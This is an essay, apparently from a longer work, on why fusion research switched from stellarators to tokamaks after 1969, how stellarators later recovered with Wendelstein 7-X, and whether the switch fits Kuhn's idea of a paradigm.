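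Oak Ridge proposed a larger ring with superconducting coils. Princeton, working with Westinghouse, proposed a smaller one with water-cooled copper coils that was in many ways an enlarged PLT. The AEC called a meeting in Washington on 9–11 July 1974 to hear the studies. Its coordinating committee, which included the fusion directors of Livermore and Los Alamos as well as those of Princeton and Oak Ridge, then recommended going ahead. Rosenbluth, Coppi, Fowler and Gottlieb all endorsed the decision. Hirsch's division chose Princeton as the site, and the machine became the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR).

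The T-3 result was only part of the reason for the scale of this commitment. The 1973 oil embargo had made governments anxious about energy, and Meade says the American fusion budget grew fifteenfold in ten years. The tokamak was the approach best able to use the money, because several laboratories had repeated and extended the Soviet results and Princeton was ready to propose a larger version of a familiar machine.

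The magazine asked Furth why Princeton should build TFTR before PLT was finished. He replied that TFTR was only a mild extrapolation from PLT, and that results from PLT would arrive while TFTR's design could still change. The AEC estimated the cost of TFTR at $200 million, about ten times what the four laboratories had spent on all 13 devices in the 1972 audit.

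## Whether the stellarator lost a fair contest

Princeton gave up stellarators largely because one tokamak had outperformed one stellarator. T-3 and Model C differed in much more than the way they twisted the magnetic field, so T-3 could have performed better for reasons that had little to do with being a tokamak. If so, the evidence of 1969 did not settle whether the tokamak was the better concept.

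### T-3 and Model C side by side

| | T-3 | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Circular ring, about 6 metres around | Racetrack, 12 metres around |
| Plasma radius | 10–15 cm | 5–7.5 cm |
| Magnetic field | Up to 3.5 tesla | Typically 3.5 tesla |
| Heating | Plasma current only | Plasma current, plus a 4-megawatt radio source |
| Field accuracy | Team found the stray sideways field and cancelled it | Special coils smoothed the joins between bends and straights |
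| Temperature | Electrons up to 1 keV, ions 300–400 eV | 200 eV at most, or ions at 400 eV with radio waves |
| Energy confinement time | 10–20 milliseconds | About 0.5 milliseconds |

Accounts of Model C's temperature differ. According to *Garching shows stellarators may be good after all*, a Physics Today report of August 1980, no stellarator of that generation passed 200 eV. But Stix, who worked on the Princeton machines, says radio heating brought Model C's ions to an average of 400 eV in 1969. If he is right, Model C's ions were as hot in its last year as T-3's.

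T-3 needed far less power to reach these temperatures. A plasma the size of T-3's, with 3 × 10¹³ ions per cubic centimetre and electron and ion temperatures that add up to 1 keV, holds about 2,000 joules. Replacing that energy every 10 to 20 milliseconds takes 0.1 to 0.2 megawatts. Model C's radio source could supply 4 megawatts, though some of that would not have reached the plasma. The large difference between the machines was therefore in confinement, where T-3 was 20 to 40 times better.

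Some of T-3's advantage came from its size. In simple diffusion, confinement time grows with the square of the plasma's radius, so widening Model C's plasma to a radius of 12 centimetres would have raised its confinement time from half a millisecond to between 1.3 and 2.9 milliseconds. T-3 would still have been ahead by a factor of at least 3 and perhaps 15, even though Bohm's formula predicts that its hotter plasma should have leaked faster. T-3 therefore held heat better for reasons beyond its larger size.

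### What was wrong with Model C

Harold Furth, who had reportedly resisted the conversion of Model C, told Physics Today in 1980 that the machine had been "simply too skinny". Its ring was 20 times as wide as its plasma, against about 8 times for T-3. This matters for a plasma that a current heats. The safety factor q limits the current density to 2B/(μ₀qR), so the heating in each unit of volume grows at most as (B/R)². Losses by diffusion grow as 1/a², where a is the plasma's radius. The ratio of heating to loss therefore goes as

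(aB/qR)².

With the same field, safety factor and rate of diffusion, T-3 has an advantage of (20/8.3)², or nearly sixfold. Furth's diagnosis is close to the argument Shafranov and Braginskii used to save T-3 in 1958.

Model C's conversion to a tokamak supports the idea that its thin plasma had put it at a disadvantage. Removing the helical windings let the Princeton engineers make the plasma almost three times as wide, and the temperature and confinement improved. But they had also changed several other things, and a thin plasma explains Model C's low temperature more easily than its rapid loss of plasma. The Princeton group had found losses near the Bohm rate even with no heating current.

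With the coils of the time, choosing a stellarator meant accepting a thin plasma. Helical windings take up room inside the main coils. When the German group at Garching planned a fatter stellarator in the 1970s, it found that the magnetic forces on the windings would be too large without heavy bracing, so it settled for a plasma 10 centimetres in radius.

Other physicists blamed errors in the magnetic field. In a good stellarator the field lines wind around nested surfaces, and a particle has to cross these surfaces to escape. A small unwanted field can break some of them into tubes called magnetic islands, and a particle can then travel outwards across an island just by following its field line. Wobig (1982), in *Stellarators*, thought that a racetrack was especially prone to islands because its shape is so far from a circle. Some physicists also suspected the fields where the bends met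 the straight sections.

There is direct evidence against this diagnosis. Late in Model C's operation, the Princeton group sent an electron beam around the machine many times to trace its field. According to Stix, the group found large islands only when it deliberately distorted the field, and the islands under normal conditions were too small to explain the losses. The group presumably mapped the field without a hot plasma, so it could have missed islands that the plasma created.

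The third diagnosis concerns the paths of individual particles. A stellarator's helical coils add ripples to its magnetic field, so the field's strength rises and falls along each field line. A particle moving slowly along the line can get trapped between two regions of strong field, as in a magnetic mirror. It then stops travelling around the tube, so its vertical drift doesn't average out, and it drifts towards the wall until a collision frees it. *Development of a Simple Stellarator using Tilted Circular Toroidal Field Coils*, a 2026 design study, still gives this ripple as the reason stellarators confine particles poorly.

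If the drift speed is v and collisions free the particle ν times a second, each step is v/ν long, and the diffusion coefficient is roughly

D ≈ ν(v/ν)² = v²/ν.

The drift speed is proportional to temperature and the collision rate to T^(−3/2), so D grows as T^(7/2). Doubling the temperature makes this leak 11 times worse but only doubles Bohm diffusion. Losses in Model C followed Bohm's formula over a wide range of conditions, so bad orbits probably did not cause the losses Princeton measured. But they would have become a serious problem in a reactor, and in 1969 nobody knew how to design a stellarator without them.

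Later machines gave a better test of the stellarator than any argument about Model C. Lees (1981), in *A Summary of Containment Experiments on the PROTO-CLEO Stellarator, 1968-1974*, reports that this small Culham machine held injected plasma for as long as expected if collisions were the only cause of loss, although he could not prove that they were. Stronger evidence comes from Garching's Wendelstein VII-A, which had helical windings, unimproved orbits and the same 20-to-1 proportions as Model C. Wobig reports that its ions lost energy at close to the rate expected from collisions and that its electrons kept their energy about as well as those in a comparable tokamak.

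So neither thin proportions nor poor orbits were enough to produce Bohm losses. Wendelstein VII-A was circular, which supports the racetrack diagnosis but fits poorly with the electron-beam measurements. Its plasma was also wider, and Physics Today attributed the improvement to many small refinements. Nobody seems to have established exactly what caused Model C's losses, but Wendelstein VII-A's performance makes it very unlikely that Model C failed simply because it was a stellarator.

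### What symmetry and a current are worth

A tokamak is the same all the way around the ring, and this protects it from the orbit problem. Because no point on the ring differs from any other, a particle that doesn't collide keeps a fixed value of

P = mRv_φ + eψ,

where m and e are its mass and charge, v_φ is its speed along the ring, and ψ measures the magnetic flux of the current's field. Moving outwards by Δr changes ψ by RB_pΔr. The particle can pay for that only by changing its speed along the ring, so

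Δr ≈ mΔv_φ/(eB_p).

A deuterium ion at 400 eV typically moves at about 140 kilometres a second. In T-3, where the poloidal field B_p was about 0.08 tesla, a change in speed of that size would let the ion stray less than 4 centimetres. A stellarator lacks the tokamak's axial symmetry, which guarantees this limit, and physicists in the 1960s could not easily compute how a stellarator's particles would move.

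The tokamak's other advantage, heating by its own current, did not last. Neutral beams became available in the 1970s, and tokamaks came to need them too. Once beams could heat the plasma, a stellarator no longer needed a fat torus.

The current also has lasting drawbacks. A transformer drives it by changing the magnetic flux through the ring, so if the flux can change by a total Φ and the current needs a voltage V, the pulse ends after a time Φ/V. In 1980 physicists expected a tokamak reactor to run for about an hour at a time, and each restart would heat and cool the structure, fatiguing the metal. Radio waves or beams can keep the current going, but they use power. T. K. Chu, a longtime supporter of stellarators at Princeton, argued that only a stellarator could burn its fuel with no power input beyond that for its coils.

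The tokamak's other drawback is disruptions. If its current becomes unstable, the plasma can collapse within thousandths of a second and dump its heat and magnetic energy into the walls. Issues in Science and Technology's *Fusion Research*, an attack on the tokamak as a power plant, cites a 2011 estimate that local heat loads during a disruption in ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, would exceed the melting threshold of some wall panels tenfold. ITER therefore needs a system to lessen the effects of disruptions. The article also criticizes the tokamak's size, cost and radioactive components, but a stellarator burning the same fuel would share most of those problems. The objection about disruptions applies to tokamaks in particular. Wobig reports that the helical field in stellarators suppressed the instabilities that cause disruptions, even when the plasma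 carried a current.

### The stellarator's recovery

The first Wendelstein machines at Garching copied Model C's racetrack, according to *An Introduction to Stellarators* (2019). Wendelstein VII-A was the first stellarator shown to hold a plasma of significant pressure with no current in it. The Garching group heated the plasma with a current, switched on neutral beams and then turned the current off. At first it lost the plasma every time, because the twist in the magnetic field fell with the current and passed through a value at which the plasma became unstable. The group solved this by raising the current in the helical coils as the plasma current fell, at the same rate, which kept the twist nearly constant.

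The energy confinement time rose from about 5 milliseconds to 20 in pure stellarator operation. At a density of 10¹⁴ per cubic centimetre, density times confinement time was 2 × 10¹², at least five times the value for tokamaks of similar size. The temperature was only 700 eV, a tenth of what Princeton's PLT tokamak had reached with ten times the plasma volume. Furth said physicists now had two approaches that seemed adequate, though he did not want them to drop all other work for stellarators.

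The orbit problem remained, and designers eventually solved it with computers. In 1972 Wobig and Stephan Rehker had proposed replacing the helical windings with a single set of twisted coils. If each coil can have its own shape, a designer can choose the field first and then calculate coils to produce it. Garching used such coils in its next machine, Wendelstein 7-AS, and the designers expected its field to halve one kind of collisional loss. *Adjoint methods for stellarator shape optimization and sensitivity analysis* (2020) calls that machine a significant breakthrough.

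It also helped that theorists discovered that a particle's slow drift depends on how the field strength varies over each magnetic surface, and hardly at all on the surface's shape in space. A stellarator can therefore look very irregular and still have a symmetry in the field strength its particles encounter. This quasi-symmetry restores something close to the conserved quantity P. The next German machine, Wendelstein 7-X in Greifswald, uses a related arrangement, in which trapped particles drift around the centre of the plasma instead of out of it.

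The Wendelstein 7-X stellarator has 50 superconducting coils, each about 3.5 metres high. Assembly began in 2005, and the machine made its first plasma in December 2015, which reached a million degrees and lasted a tenth of a second. By February 2023 it could hold a plasma for more than eight minutes, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Ten years of Wendelstein 7-X* (2025).

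Wendelstein 7-X produced its best results so far in the campaign that ended in May 2025. In one experiment the team put 1.8 gigajoules into a plasma over 360 seconds, an average of 5 megawatts. In others, with a weaker magnetic field, the ions reached about 40 million degrees (3.4 keV) and the plasma pressure reached about 3 per cent of the magnetic pressure. A power station would need 4 to 5 per cent. *Overview of Wendelstein 7-X high-performance operation* (Grulke, Acton and colleagues, 2026) also reports the highest triple products of any stellarator. The triple product is density times temperature times confinement time, and a power station needs about 3 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre.

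The team held its best value for 43 seconds. In *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics announced that this beat every tokamak at that duration. It added a correction within a month, after physicists from JET, the European tokamak in Britain that closed in 2023, sent it unpublished results showing comparable values for up to 60 seconds. The institute now calls the two machines joint leaders and points out that JET had three times the plasma volume. For pulses of a few seconds, JET and the Japanese tokamak JT-60U are still well ahead.

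The newest analysis, from September 2026, is about what limits the machine now. Heating raises the temperature, but turbulence carries the heat away unless the density falls steeply from the centre outwards. Frozen hydrogen pellets can create this density profile by delivering fuel deep inside the plasma. *Pellet-Size Scaling of Quasi-Steady-State Plasma Performance in Wendelstein 7-X* (Fujii, Villalobos Granados and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pulse in which the stored energy rose from under 0.4 megajoules to about 1 as the first pellets went in and the heating increased. It stopped rising after about the fourth pellet, because a hot plasma evaporates pellets before they get far in. The pellets happened to vary in size, and the stored energy they could sustain grew as the 0.68 power of that size. If the trend continues, pellets twice the size would sustain about 60 per cent more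 energy.

Storing a megajoule with 5 megawatts of heating implies an energy confinement time of about 0.2 seconds, 400 times Model C's. The plasma's radius is 60 centimetres, so size alone would account for a factor of between 64 and 144. The rest is a real improvement, achieved at a much higher temperature.

Tokamaks have meanwhile done better at running continuously than their critics expected. *Global Fusion Energy Trends*, a 2026 survey by the European Union agency Fusion for Energy, lists plasmas of 1,066 seconds in China's EAST and 1,337 seconds in France's WEST, both in early 2025. The longest plasmas have therefore been in tokamaks. The target for the Wendelstein 7-X stellarator is 30 minutes.

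### Two verdicts

Jassby, a physicist retired from the Princeton laboratory, gave the harsher judgement in a 2008 letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly. He thought the switch of 1968–69 was right and perhaps the most important episode in the American magnetic fusion programme. Successive tokamaks had improved, while American stellarators had disappointed. Princeton and the Department of Energy nevertheless shut down TFTR in the mid-1990s and planned a stellarator, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment (NCSX). In Jassby's view, complicated machines appeal to theorists with supercomputers, but "Nature is indifferent to both". The department cancelled NCSX before it was finished.

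The letter leaves out some of the arguments for this view. Nobody could have designed Wendelstein 7-X in 1969, and its builders relied on beams, radio heating and instruments that tokamak groups had helped to develop. Shafranov and colleagues call the tokamak the "icebreaker" that cleared the way for other magnetic systems. A laboratory that wanted a hot, well-confined plasma in the 1970s was right to build a tokamak, which could already produce one. After half a century of work on both designs, tokamaks still hold the record for the triple product.

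The opposite verdict is that physicists set aside a workable concept for decades because of one flawed machine. Wobig, who admittedly worked on stellarators at Garching, says that interest declined around the world after Princeton converted Model C, mainly because of the machine's unexplained losses. Princeton converted it before anyone had found the cause. Small stellarators in Germany and Britain were already confining plasma better than Bohm's formula predicted, although the plasmas were cold. Once most of the money had gone to tokamaks, nobody made a proper second comparison. A review of the American programme, excerpted in Stellarator News' *Issue 38, March 1995* (1995), found that comparing the alternatives had not been a priority. It suggested that some concepts once judged worse than the tokamak might deserve another look.

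Jassby's verdict on the switch to tokamaks seems right on the evidence of 1969. T-3 was a good reason to build tokamaks next, and even a healthy stellarator programme would have run into the orbit problem before it had the computers to solve it. His verdict on the return to stellarators looks much weaker. NCSX never ran, so its failure is evidence that such machines are hard to build, but not of how well they confine plasma, and Wendelstein 7-X has since matched a larger tokamak over tens of seconds. T-3 also could not justify leaving the United States without a large stellarator, since a Princeton counterpart to Wendelstein VII-A might have shown during the 1970s that Model C was a poor guide to stellarators in general.

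### The designs of 2026

Fusion for Energy counts 83 fusion devices running, under construction or planned in China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States, of which 42 are active. Its maps of China and the EU list 30 devices by type.

| Type | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokamaks, including spherical ones | 10 | 6 |
| Stellarators | 1 | 5 |
| Laser fusion | 0 | 4 |
| Other magnetic designs | 2 | 2 |

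Just over half the named devices are tokamaks, though the Chinese column may count one planned tokamak twice, since the survey's total for China is 12. The share is higher among the large machines. The survey singles out ITER, SPARC, BEST and JT-60SA as the next to close the gap between high performance and long operation, and all four are tokamaks.

The tokamak is less dominant among private companies, at least in Europe. Of the seven companies on the EU map, three are working on stellarators, three on lasers, one on a magnetic mirror and none on a tokamak. In China, three of the four private companies on the map have tokamaks. Proxima Fusion of Munich, the best-funded European stellarator company, raised €411 million in 2026 for a demonstration machine called Alpha, according to *Fusion over coal and steel*. Its industrial partners delivered the first metal plate for its magnets in November,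 according to Hochwarth (2026) in *Kernfusion made in Germany*.

Investors are relying on calculations as much as on results. *Innovation Dynamics and Technological Maturity in the Fusion Sector* (Dering, Wimmers and von Hirschhausen, 2026) compares public and private projects across the main reactor types and finds that none, tokamak or otherwise, yet meets the technical and economic criteria for a working power reactor.

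## Whether the switch was the adoption of a paradigm in Kuhn's sense

Whether the switch to tokamaks was the adoption of a paradigm depends on which of Thomas Kuhn's senses of the word one uses. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn, a historian and philosopher, used it in one sense to mean a successful example that scientists follow before they fully understand it. By the mid-1970s many of the world's fusion laboratories had a tokamak, though nobody could fully explain why tokamaks held heat as well as they did. Weisel quotes Harold Furth of Princeton as saying, "No one yet understands how tokamaks work," and adding that this had not kept the Russians from getting on with the job.

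### How a field acquires its first paradigm

Kuhn introduces the paradigm in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science* as an achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from competing approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. It combines theory, applications and instruments, so people who learn from it also learn a way of working. Kuhn uses the term "normal science" for the detailed research that follows, and he thinks most scientists spend their whole careers on it.

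In what Kuhn called the pre-paradigm stage, a field has only competing schools. Before Newton, each writer on optics felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Writers chose their own observations because there was no standard set that everyone had to explain, and they addressed much of their work to the other schools.

Kuhn's fullest example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and charging by friction as the basic phenomena, treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction. Another group considered repulsion equally basic but explained conduction no better. Others thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction but fitted poorly with many cases of attraction and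 repulsion.

In Kuhn's view, a paradigm has to look better than its rivals, but it never explains everything. One of his examples is Benjamin Franklin's theory that electricity is a fluid. The idea of an electric fluid had led people to try to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Franklin explained the jar by supposing that charging it adds fluid to one side of the glass and drives an equal amount off the other. Kuhn considered this explanation the best argument for Franklin's theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

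Sometime between 1740 and 1780, electricians began to take the foundations of their field for granted. They found few new kinds of electrical effect, but they learned to measure charge reliably, built special instruments and started writing articles for one another instead of books for the educated public. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electric fluids rather than one, and electricians remained divided about it for years. They soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps carried on with the same research. The older schools died out, and the abbé Nollet, once the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself "the last of his Sect", as Franklin put it, apart from one pupil.

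Kuhn adds that a group has usually gained specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum when it first accepts a paradigm. He allows exceptions, two of which bear on fusion. The rule does not hold for medicine, technology or law, which exist mainly to meet a need outside science. A field that grew out of already mature specialties, such as biochemistry, can also skip the stage of competing schools.

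The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains why agreement about one solved problem leads to broader agreement. The solution comes with particular theories, instruments and procedures, so researchers who accept it accept those too. They then draw new puzzles and ways of solving them from it, and judge new solutions by comparing them with it.

### The 1969 postscript

In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn says a sympathetic reader found him using "paradigm" in at least 22 ways. Kuhn attributes most of these to loose writing and keeps two.

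In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a research community share that explains why they mostly understand one another and agree. Kuhn renamed this the disciplinary matrix. It includes formulas that nobody in the group disputes, such as Newton's f = ma, and models, which range from firm beliefs about what exists to handy pictures such as gas molecules as billiard balls. It also includes values, such as accuracy and consistency, and exemplars, which Kuhn listed last.

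An exemplar is a paradigm in the narrow sense, a concrete solved problem that people use as a model for solving others. Students need exemplars because a formula such as f = ma does not tell them which forces to look for in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers use them too. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he saw that a pendulum behaves in the same way. Christiaan Huygens then analysed a solid pendulum by imagining it as many of Galileo's small ones joined together. Daniel Bernoulli in turn treated water flowing out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum. If the water leaves at speed v through a hole at depth h, and each drop could rise as high as the surface it came from, then

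v²/2g = h, so v = √(2gh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. All three problems rest on the same law. Each man made progress by seeing that a new problem resembled an old one.

Kuhn came to regret using "paradigm" more broadly than this. In *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kindi quotes him complaining that he had ended up using the word for "the whole bloody tradition".

Kuhn also corrected his account of schools in the postscript, where he held that every school has paradigms, even in an immature field. As a field matures, the kind of paradigm changes. A mature field has one that picks out challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed.

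Kuhn also advised historians to identify a community first, for example from its conferences and correspondence, and then ask what its members share. The communities he had in mind typically had about a hundred members, and he thought a revolution could occur among fewer than 25. The switch from stellarators to tokamaks was therefore not too small to count as a revolution.

### T-3 compared with the Leyden jar

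The table turns Kuhn's account into five tests and applies them to electricity and to fusion.

| Test | Electricity | Magnetic fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Schools at first disagree about fundamentals | Rival views of what electricity is | Rival machines, but the same basic equations |
| One achievement draws lasting adherents | Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar | T-3, once Culham and Princeton had confirmed it |
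| It leaves many problems to solve | Measuring charge and electric force | Heating, size, impurities, plasma shape |
| Rival schools fade | Nollet was nearly the last of his | Large stellarators vanished in America, but mirrors and theta pinches lasted for years |
| Specialist training and literature follow | Articles for fellow electricians | Already in place by 1961 |

The strongest evidence that the switch was the adoption of a paradigm is how other laboratories used T-3. Kuhn wrote that scientists rarely copy a paradigm and instead apply it to new and harder cases, as courts do with an earlier decision in the common law. Princeton's Symmetric Tokamak was the nearest thing to a copy, and most of the important machines after it tried something new. Princeton's ATC compressed the plasma, Ormak heated it with beams, Alcator used a stronger field, the Doublet machines changed the plasma's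 shape and PLT made it bigger. These experiments made sense only to people who already believed that a tokamak could hold a hot plasma. The Soviet group had also shown how to run one, with a clean metal chamber, a carefully corrected magnetic field and a safety factor q well above 1.

Shafranov's rule that q must be greater than 1 is a good example of a formula that a community shares. According to Mirnov, Artsimovich expected everybody in his tokamak department to know it, and it later became standard for all tokamaks.

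Another sign of normal science is how researchers respond to disappointing results. PLT's confinement time fell well short of its designers' hopes. If size was the only important difference between PLT and T-3, confinement time grew as about the 1.2 power of the plasma's radius instead of the square. In the 1960s, people had taken Model C's failure as evidence that perhaps no ring-shaped machine could work. PLT's shortfall didn't raise similar doubts about the tokamak. Physicists used the result to improve their estimate of how confinement depends on size, and Princeton continued building TFTR.

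Kuhn argued that researchers find numerical laws only when a paradigm guides what they measure. People who had weighed electrical forces on ordinary balances found no simple pattern. Coulomb found one because he already thought of electricity as acting between particles at a distance, and built an instrument to measure the force between small charges. Something similar probably happened in fusion. Confinement times from pinches, mirrors and stellarators had been hard to compare, but physicists could plot the results from a dozen tokamaks on one graph.

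The fading of rival approaches is weaker evidence for a paradigm. Weisel counted papers at the annual meetings of the American Physical Society's plasma division. Tokamaks were the subject of 24 of 520 papers in 1970 (5 per cent) and 89 of 715 in 1973 (12 per cent). But the 1973 meeting also included 116 papers on plasmas made with lasers. The American government had declassified laser fusion, which heats and compresses a small fuel pellet, in 1972. Much of that work was new only to the public, but fusion research as a whole was clearly not converging on one approach.

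The older rivals disappeared slowly, and money was a major reason. Los Alamos kept its big theta pinch, Scyllac, until 1976, when costs were rising and the machine had technical problems. Livermore lost its largest mirror machine, MFTF-B, in 1986 as budgets fell. The theorist Norman Rostoker thought that physicists had to "sing in harmony" to keep Congress paying, because it gave large sums only to a community that seemed sure of its approach. Admitting a mistake might have ended their funding. In Kuhn's account, scientists unite because an achievement has convinced them. Physicists under the pressure Rostoker described might have looked just as united while keeping their doubts to themselves, so their unanimity in the 1970s is poor evidence of what they believed.

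Some researchers openly disagreed. Richard Post, who led the mirror work at Livermore, later criticised the field's reliance on the tokamak, which he thought had proved "intractable to detailed theoretical analysis". Unlike Nollet, Kuhn's example of a scientist left isolated by holding to an older view, Post had a large programme behind him throughout the 1970s, and his colleagues continued to read his reviews of the field.

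### What the rival groups already shared

The electricians disagreed about what electricity was. Nobody in fusion research had a comparable disagreement about plasma. At an international conference in 1961, Marshall Rosenbluth, one of the leading American plasma theorists, reported "almost universal acceptance of the Boltzmann equation" as a description of it. This equation follows f, the number of particles at each position x with each velocity v:

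∂f/∂t + v·∂f/∂x + (e/m)(E + v × B)·∂f/∂v = C.

Here E and B are the electric and magnetic fields, e and m are a particle's charge and mass, and C is the effect of collisions. The terms on the left describe how f changes with time, as particles move from place to place, and as the fields accelerate them.

Most of the theories that fusion physicists used were approximations of this equation. If collisions are so rare that C can be set to zero, it becomes the Vlasov equation. If C describes the electrical forces between passing particles, it becomes the Fokker–Planck equation, which Rosenbluth and two colleagues used in the mid-1950s to calculate how fast plasma leaks from the ends of a magnetic mirror. Under suitable conditions, averaging over velocities gives the equations of a conducting fluid, which the Princeton theorists used to study instabilities. Theorists could argue about which approximation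 suited a given machine, but they could check it against the same equation.

Fusion researchers also worked on one another's machines, whereas Nollet would probably not have helped Franklin with his work. Rosenbluth analysed both the Los Alamos pinch and the Livermore mirror. Martin Kruskal of Princeton, the home of the stellarator, worked with James Tuck of Los Alamos on whether a pinch could be stable.

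Since the groups agreed on the physics and on what a good plasma would be, a measurement could settle an argument between them. Kuhn (1962) compares a choice between paradigms to a political revolution, in which the two sides recognise no common authority and fall back on persuasion. Artsimovich and Gottlieb did have a common authority, because they meant the same thing by electron temperature and accepted the same theory of how electrons scatter light. When laser measurements showed that Artsimovich was right, Gottlieb had his laboratory's largest machine converted into a tokamak.

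The laser measurement settled how hot the plasma was, though, and not which machine was the most promising for a reactor. Kuhn's postscript is more helpful on that question. Scientists can share values and still weigh them differently, he wrote, as Einstein and Bohr did when they disagreed about whether the inconsistencies of early quantum theory were intolerable. Fusion physicists all wanted a hot, long-lasting plasma. They would also have liked to be able to calculate its behavior and run the machine continuously. Post cared a great deal about calculation, supporters of the stellarator cared about continuous running, and Furth, by the 1970s, wanted results. Measuring the temperature could not have decided among these priorities. Kuhn thought this kind of variety useful because it spreads a community's risks, and Garching's decision to keep its stellarators had that effect.

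Plasma physics acquired the professional features of a mature science about a decade before the T-3 result, so T-3 could not have produced them. The American Physical Society founded its plasma division in April 1959, and Princeton's graduate programme in plasma physics opened the following January. *The Plasma Archipelago* (Weisel 2017) describes the publication of many books at about the same time, including textbooks for graduate students. The main cause was the end of secrecy in 1958, which let fusion physicists publish and recruit. Kuhn's account allows for such cases, because he tied journals and societies to a first paradigm only for the period before they became prestigious in themselves.

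Physicists who moved from stellarators to tokamaks kept the same equations and journals, and at Princeton even some of the same hardware. That seems more like a change of machine than of world-view. In *Kuhn's Philosophy of Science*, a student's draft on the Princeton laboratory's website, Hazony (2011) asks whether Kuhn's theory applies to engineering at all. Kuhn gave some grounds for doubt when he distinguished technology from science. But the tokamak groups spent much of their time finding out how a plasma loses heat, which is research by any standard.

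This research was lopsided, however. Much of Kuhn's normal science consists of bringing facts and theory into closer agreement, but tokamak groups had many more facts than predictions. Hazony quotes the journalist Robin Herman on a 1984 conference in England, where the groups reported gains from "brute force", meaning larger machines and more heating, and little new theory. Furth had changed his mind by then. He complained that the world was competing over hardware and ought to compete over ideas as well. He and Post had argued for much the same thing in 1964, before the tokamak boom.

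### Whether plasma physics was pre-paradigmatic

Harold Grad, a theorist at New York University, reviewed the whole of plasma physics for *Physics Today* in 1969, the year of the laser measurement. "No evident single focus unites the subject", he wrote, beyond a desire to learn about ionised matter that conducts electricity. He said that plasmas behave in more varied ways than air, water, peanut butter and superfluid helium put together. He did not expect one theory to cover them all, and thought physicists should look for very many theories for many different plasmas.

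Taken alone, this could describe a field without a paradigm. Weisel compares plasma physics in the 1960s to a group of islands. Specialists in electrical discharges, the upper atmosphere, stars, spacecraft and fusion worked mostly apart, with money from different agencies. Leonard Loeb, a discharge expert at Berkeley, called the fusion researchers "conceited little know it alls" who would not learn atomic physics. The fusion researchers could be just as dismissive. In 1961 the American committee for the first big international fusion conference turned down a paper by Lewi Tonks, who had helped to found plasma physics in the 1920s. Although no school had yet won, this looks rather similar to Kuhn's account of how a profession excludes members who cling to an older school.

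But the islands Grad described shared the kind of foundations that the electricians had disputed. They had different problems, methods and funders, but still relied on Maxwell's equations, fluid dynamics and statistical mechanics. In 1965 Bruno Coppi and two French colleagues used the Vlasov equation, familiar from fusion theory, to predict how magnetic field lines break and reconnect in the tail of the Earth's magnetic field. William Allis and two colleagues at MIT sorted the known waves in cold plasmas by density and magnetic field on a single diagram, and Thomas Stix of Princeton opened his textbook with it. A field in Kuhn's early stage would not have had a common chart to teach from.

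Other physicists also considered the foundations settled, and thought less of the subject as a result. In a 1972 review by the US National Research Council, a panel rating the branches of physics gave parts of plasma physics high marks for "ripeness for exploration", but gave all of it low marks for its potential for discovering fundamental laws.

Plasma physics therefore resembles biochemistry, which Kuhn treated as an exception, since both grew out of specialties that were already mature. T-3 did not unify plasma physics either. In the 1970s small university groups lost their funding to the big fusion machines. Harry Robertson of Miami, who had helped organise a conference on plasma instabilities in 1966, gave up plasma research when the AEC stopped paying for it.

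The narrower field of confinement in ring-shaped machines is harder to judge by Kuhn's 1969 test, which is that in a mature field a clever enough researcher can count on success. Some of the best physicists in America had worked for years on Model C's losses without finding the cause. Grad blamed the machine's complicated magnetic field, which produced too many effects of similar size for anyone to isolate one. After 1970 a competent group could build a tokamak, expect it to work, and then try to improve it. By Kuhn's test, ring-shaped confinement matured around 1970, although its theoretical foundations were much older.

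### The Bohm limit as a possible paradigm

T-3 may have overthrown a paradigm rather than established one. Bohm's formula had shaped people's expectations. Evgeny Velikhov, who later led the Soviet fusion programme, recalled at the Tenth International Conference on Plasma Physics that he had "believed in Bohm diffusion" and, like many of his listeners, had thought the stellarator more reliable than the tokamak. He counted himself among the deserters who left fusion research in those years.

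Velikhov said that he had believed in Bohm's formula for reasons of dimensionality, presumably meaning an argument from units. A diffusion coefficient has units of area divided by time. So does kT/(eB), because kT/e is a voltage, and a voltage divided by a magnetic field has those same units. If diffusion depends only on temperature, charge and field, its coefficient must therefore be a fixed number times kT/(eB). In Bohm's formula, that number is one sixteenth.

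The argument fails if anything else matters. Suppose diffusion also depends on how the radius ρ of a particle's orbit compares with the radius a of the plasma. Then

D = (kT/eB) × F(ρ/a),

and the units say nothing about the function F. In T-3 an ion's orbit was about a millimetre in radius and the plasma about 12 centimetres, so ρ/a was roughly 0.01. If F were simply equal to ρ/a, plasma would leak about six times more slowly than Bohm's formula predicts. Units alone could never show that Bohm diffusion was universal.

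The Bohm limit was also an odd sort of paradigm, because nobody had achieved anything with it. It gave researchers no solved problem to build on, and mostly gave them a reason to leave. Many never accepted it. Artsimovich told his American hosts in 1969 that neither theory nor experiment justified treating the stellarator's failure as a law of nature. There were also counterexamples besides T-3. Between 1966 and 1969, Francis Chen and his student David Mosher, at Princeton, confined a small potassium plasma for twice the Bohm time by twisting its magnetic field, which suppressed a type of wave that carried plasma outwards. Amasa Bishop told a congressional committee that American results like these also showed the Bohm time was not an upper limit.

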